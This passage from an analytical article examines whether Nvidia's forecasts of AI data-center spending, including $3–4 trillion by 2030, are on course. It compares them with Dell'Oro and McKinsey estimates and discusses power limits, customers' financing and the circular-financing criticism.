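Kress raised Nvidia's growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). At that rate, total revenue would be about $740 billion for the year, and data-center revenue since the start of 2025 would pass $1 trillion in the quarter to October 2027. To meet the demand it expects, Nvidia has made commitments to suppliers and customers that Shilov puts at $540 billion.

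### Was Huang more accurate than the analysts?

In 2024 Huang was slightly more cautious than Dell'Oro. In August, Dell'Oro Group's *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* (2024) forecast that spending would grow by an average of 24% a year until 2028. Starting from $300 billion in 2023, this would have taken the four-year total past $2 trillion in 2027, up to two years before Huang's Dubai deadline. In November Huang moved his date back to 2030. Both forecasts were too low, but Dell'Oro's was closer.

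In March 2025 Huang repeated an analyst forecast, but he chose one more optimistic than Dell'Oro's. A few weeks earlier, Dell'Oro had expected annual spending to pass $1 trillion by 2029, according to Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2025), while Huang's chart showed spending passing that level in 2028. In August 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025) forecast $1.2 trillion for 2029, which implies about $1 trillion in 2028, in line with Huang's chart. By early 2026 the firm expected spending to approach $1 trillion that year, "sooner than anticipated," as Business Journal Daily reported.

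Dell'Oro was also far off over shorter periods. In March 2025 it expected spending to grow 30% that year, according to CIO Dive, but spending grew 57%. Huang's chart was no more accurate. It showed $500 billion for 2025, almost exactly what Dell'Oro's 30% forecast gives on the chart's narrower measure. Actual spending on that measure was about $590 billion.

Wall Street analysts also underestimated spending. In November 2025, Kress said analysts expected top cloud companies to spend about $600 billion in 2026, over $200 billion more than they had expected at the start of 2025. Their original estimate was therefore under $400 billion, little more than half of what the big four alone now plan to spend. Analysts were much closer when forecasting a single Nvidia quarter, expecting $101.9 billion of data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter, 5% less than Nvidia reported.

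Huang's market forecasts therefore show no special foresight, but the order figures drew on information about customers' plans that outside analysts did not have.

| Claim | Test | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base doubles to $2 trillion by 2028 or early 2029 | Four years of worldwide capex pass $2 trillion | True by about mid-2026 | High |
| Accelerated computing replaces CPU data centers by about 2033 | Purchases of CPU servers fall as accelerated ones rise | Not so far, since both grew | High for the result to date, low for 2033 |
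| No pause in buying | No quarterly fall in Nvidia's data-center revenue or annual fall in worldwide capex | True through October 2026 | High, though the end of the forecast period is unclear |
| Annual spending reaches $1 trillion by 2028 | Worldwide capex in one calendar year | Likely in 2026, or 2027 on a narrower measure; the big four alone are not there yet | High for 2028, medium for 2026 |
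| $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2026 | Data-center revenue since the start of 2025, less older chips | On course, with about $549 billion before subtracting older chips | High if networking counts, low if not |
| At least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027 | Same | On course for autumn 2027 | Medium, since most of 2027's sales are still to come |

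## Is $3–4 trillion by 2030 on course?

The world will almost certainly spend a total of $3–4 trillion on AI data centers between 2026 and 2030. Spending that much in 2030 alone, as Nvidia now forecasts, is much less certain. Spending in 2026 is ahead of the pace needed to reach that annual level, but it would still have to triple or quadruple in four years, and shortages of power or money could prevent that.

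### The two readings in numbers

If $3–4 trillion is the total for the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $600–800 billion a year. Kress put worldwide data-center spending at $600 billion in 2025, so spending could stay at that level and still reach $3 trillion.

If the forecast means spending in 2030 alone, $3 trillion is five times the 2025 figure. Spending would have to grow by 38% a year to reach that amount, and by 46% a year to reach $4 trillion.

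| Spending, $ billions | $3 trillion in total, no growth | $3 trillion in 2030 | $4 trillion in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (starting point) | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2026 | 600 | 828 | 877 |
| 2027 | 600 | 1,142 | 1,281 |
| 2028 | 600 | 1,576 | 1,873 |
| 2029 | 600 | 2,174 | 2,737 |
| 2030 | 600 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total, 2026–2030 | 3,000 | 8,720 | 10,768 |

Dell'Oro's figures also cover all data centers, but they put 2025 spending higher, at about $715 billion. If Huang meant $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, spending would have to grow 33% to 41% a year from that level, reaching between $950 billion and $1.01 trillion in 2026. Dell'Oro's forecast for 2026 implies at least $1.07 trillion, which is above that range. Spending would then need to grow 29% to 39% a year until 2030.

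If the forecast is a five-year total, $1.07 trillion is already 27% to 36% of it. Even if annual spending stayed at that level, the total would pass $3 trillion in late 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029.

These comparisons make the forecast look easier to meet than it is, because Nvidia's range covers only AI while Dell'Oro also counts ordinary servers. Spending on sites filled with Nvidia's systems was between $277 billion and $387 billion in 2025. If the forecast means $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, spending would have to grow 51% to 71% a year from that base. The growth actually needed is somewhat lower, because the base leaves out sites that use Google's or Amazon's chips. Nvidia's data-center revenue is set to double in fiscal 2027, so AI spending alone also seems to be growing faster than the forecast requires for now, but sustaining that growth until 2030 would be much harder.

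### Nvidia now means an annual figure

Neither Huang nor Kress mentioned the $3–4 trillion range on Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call. Kress instead gave expected capex for the five largest hyperscalers of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63% (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). If all data-center spending grew at that rate, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2027 and would then need to grow only 20% to 32% a year to reach $3–4 trillion in 2030.

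Huang repeated the range on September 10 at a Goldman Sachs technology conference in San Francisco. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *高盛科技大会收官* (2026), he said that annual spending on AI infrastructure would reach $3–4 trillion by 2030. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋：我们投1块拿回100块，这算循环融资？那多来点* (2026) gives the same figure as the market's size in 2030, which also suggests a yearly amount. Kress had also called it annual in November 2025, so Nvidia's forecast should be judged as an annual figure.

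At the conference, Huang gave two reasons for the forecast. The first was that generative AI has to compute each answer, whereas computers used to retrieve stored material. The second was that shrinking transistors no longer makes chips much faster, so buyers need more equipment. Both are reasons to expect spending to grow, but they don't establish whether it will reach $2 trillion or $4 trillion.

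In August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, its first guidance a year ahead. Analysts had expected 44% (Fortune, 2026), or about $100 billion less revenue (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026). In November, Kress raised the guidance to 75%. She also said Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

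Growth of 75% is well above the 38% to 46% in the table, but some of it will come from higher prices. Kress said in August that Nvidia's price increases would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. Nvidia is also selling more of the equipment in each data center, so its revenue can grow faster than its customers' spending.

### Power

At $50–60 billion a gigawatt, $3–4 trillion pays for 50 to 80 gigawatts of new data centers. Spread over five years, that is 10 to 16 gigawatts a year. If the forecast refers to annual spending, customers would have to add all 50 to 80 gigawatts in 2030.

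Nvidia's sales give a rough estimate of how much data-center capacity is being added now. In August 2026, Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at about $25 billion for Blackwell systems and $40 billion for Rubin. Nine months earlier, Huang had said about $30 billion for Blackwell. At Kress's rates, Nvidia's fiscal 2027 sales would equip about 14 or 15 gigawatts, although some of the equipment will wait for buildings and power. Spending $3–4 trillion in total over five years would therefore require roughly the current rate of construction, while spending that much each year would require three to six times that rate.

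Individual companies' plans are smaller. Specialist AI clouds had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Kress expected them to have 8 gigawatts a year later. 中财网 reports that SpaceX, which also runs AI data centers, expects to have more than 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 5 to 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia systems total about 12 gigawatts.

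The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) forecast that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The increase equals 60 gigawatts running continuously for a year. That fits well with $3–4 trillion as a five-year total, but the paths to $3–4 trillion a year would add 145 to 215 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030. The forecast dates from April 2025, before most of the recent growth in spending, so it may be too low. It would have to be too low by a factor of two or three to be consistent with spending $3–4 trillion a year at today's cost per gigawatt.

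The cost per gigawatt is rising, however, so power limits spending less. On the August call, Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether Nvidia's $40 billion per gigawatt might rise to $60 billion or $80 billion in later generations. Huang said only that it would be higher, and that a trillion dollars of computing equipment in one gigawatt would be "a fantastic outcome." If Nvidia's share rose to $80 billion per gigawatt and everything else stayed at $20 billion, 30 to 40 gigawatts would be enough for $3–4 trillion.

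If Nvidia meets its guidance and nearly all its data-center sales in fiscal 2028 are Rubin systems, those systems will equip about 18 gigawatts of data-center capacity. That is only about a fifth more than in fiscal 2027, while revenue would be 75% higher.

Owners will also put new chips into old sites, which takes little or no extra power. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the systems Nvidia sold in fiscal 2026 are enough to equip almost 8 gigawatts of data centers. Refitting those sites with Nvidia's Rubin systems, at $40 billion per gigawatt, would cost over $300 billion, and much of that work could happen around 2030.

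Even so, customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, according to Huang, so most sites for 2030 need firm plans by 2027 or 2028. Equipment is also short. At the September conference, Huang listed chip packaging, memory, connectors, voltage regulators and wafers as problems. Kress expected supply to hold back sales until at least January 2028, and Goldman's trading team thought the shortage of AI computing could last into that year.

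### Paying for it

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). This total is not comparable with Nvidia's lower figure of $3 trillion by 2030, because it includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to data centers, and many of the lease payments will fall after 2030. The commitments would still make it expensive for these companies to stop.

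According to the same article, the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capex exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Both companies now have to draw on savings or raise money to cover the difference, while current spending is less than a third of the worldwide total Nvidia forecasts for 2030.

Customers eventually have to earn back what they spend. If Nvidia's systems make up two-thirds of a site's cost and last five years, while the building and power equipment last 20, a $3–4 trillion total would depreciate by $450–600 billion a year by the end of 2030. On the paths to $3–4 trillion a year, depreciation would be $1.3–1.6 trillion a year. AI services would have to bring in that much annually, plus the cost of electricity, staff and borrowing, before their owners made any profit.

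AI revenue is far below this level but growing quickly. Anthropic, one of the two largest independent AI developers, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing. That is $68 billion at an annual rate, up from the $7 billion that Kress quoted in November 2025. SpaceX hopes to reach an annual rate of $100 billion for all its businesses by the end of 2026. Together, the $68 billion and $100 billion are less than half of what the five-year total requires. Cloud companies have other AI revenue, and AI also improves their advertising and search businesses, an effect that is harder to measure.

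Huang is much more optimistic about the return. On the August call, he said he had heard that data centers now return their investment in less than a year. SpaceX, however, expects each gigawatt to bring in $30–50 billion of revenue in 2027. Even at the top of that range, a one-gigawatt site costing $60 billion would take more than a year to recover its cost, and longer after paying for power and staff. Recovering the investment in two years would still be an excellent return, if customers keep paying those prices while capacity multiplies.

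Kress pointed to more than $2 trillion of signed orders that cloud companies have yet to deliver. But some of the customers depend on investors' money. She said the leading AI developers were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support." She also said that venture capitalists had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of this kind of funding goes on computing. That implies about $280 billion of demand, much of which could disappear if investors lost confidence.

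At the September conference, Goldman's traders said investors were still waiting for evidence that the spending would lead to lasting profits. They also noticed that customers had started choosing cheaper models where those were good enough, instead of using as many tokens as possible.

### Nvidia's money in its customers

Huang had an interest in high forecasts, which can support Nvidia's share price and encourage suppliers to build capacity for it. He said on the August call that he wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have the same view of demand because "everybody's putting a lot of resources at play." If a high forecast leads them to invest more, it can help bring about the spending it predicts.

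Huang's earlier market forecasts turned out too low, and his financial interest does not by itself make this one wrong. But the 2030 figure carries less risk for Nvidia than its sales guidance does. If next year's sales fall short of the guidance, Nvidia will be left with supply it has agreed to buy, but little would happen to it if the world spent $2 trillion in 2030 instead of $3 trillion.

The more serious objection is that Nvidia helps pay for the demand it predicts. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, about 12% of its expected revenue for fiscal 2027. It was also arranging for six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. It guarantees some specialist clouds a minimum income from part of a data center, which reassures their lenders, and receives a share of any rental revenue above that minimum.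 It is providing credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing at one AI developer, which Kress did not name.

Critics call this circular financing because customers can use Nvidia's money or guarantees to buy its products. 董 reports in *高盛TMT大会第三天* that they compare it to the arrangements that helped bring down the telecommunications equipment maker Lucent after the internet boom.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected AI developers that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028. If Nvidia's revenue grows 75% that year, their share would be about $185 billion. If Nvidia lost all those sales without replacing them, its revenue would grow by about 31%, below the 38% needed for the lower annual path.

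It would probably replace many of them, at least next year. Kress said customers' forecasts implied that sales would double, which was more than Nvidia could supply. Subtracting $185 billion from doubled sales would still leave growth of more than 50%, though some of those forecasts must come from the same developers.

Nvidia's main defense is that the systems would keep their value. Kress said Nvidia could move them to other customers, and that investment-grade companies would use or back the remaining three-quarters of its business. This defense is good if one AI developer fails but poor if demand falls everywhere, because the other customers would then have spare systems too.

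Huang's own reply was less careful: he said that Nvidia put in $1 and got $100 back, and that if this was circular financing, he wanted more of it. That ratio cannot describe sales so far, because Nvidia's data-center revenue from early 2023 to October 2026 was about $628 billion, or 13 times its investment in AI developers, and most of that revenue came from other customers. Huang made a better argument when he said that Nvidia checks that a company has real contracts with its own customers before investing.

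Goldman's analysts agreed with him that the arrangements were not circular financing, citing the size of the returns and the variety of investors. But Goldman is one of the six firms raising the $500 billion, so it also has an interest in the answer.

### Other forecasts for 2030

*The cost of compute* (McKinsey, 2025) estimated that the world would spend $6.7 trillion on data centers from 2025 to 2030, including $5.2 trillion for AI. Its scenarios for AI ranged from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. McKinsey is a consulting firm that advises many of these companies but does not sell chips.

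McKinsey's figures are totals for 2025–2030, while Nvidia's $3–4 trillion is annual. If spending started at $600–715 billion in 2025 and grew steadily, totaling $6.7 trillion by 2030, it would be about $1.6–1.8 trillion in 2030. That is roughly half of Nvidia's range, even though it includes non-AI equipment. McKinsey's $5.2 trillion total for AI is well above $3–4 trillion. But spending that grew to Nvidia's annual figure by 2030 would total $9.3–11.4 trillion over the same six years, which is more than even McKinsey's highest scenario.

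Dell'Oro's August 2025 forecast was lower still, at $1.2 trillion for 2029. Another year of growth at its 21% rate would bring the total to about $1.45 trillion in 2030.

Both forecasts are over a year old, and spending has exceeded them. Steady growth to McKinsey's total would have meant spending of about $750–840 billion in 2026, far below the $1.07 trillion that Dell'Oro's figures now imply. If everyone else's spending grows as fast in 2027 as the top five hyperscalers' is expected to, global spending will reach McKinsey's 2030 level about three years early. It would then be a little over half of $3 trillion a year.
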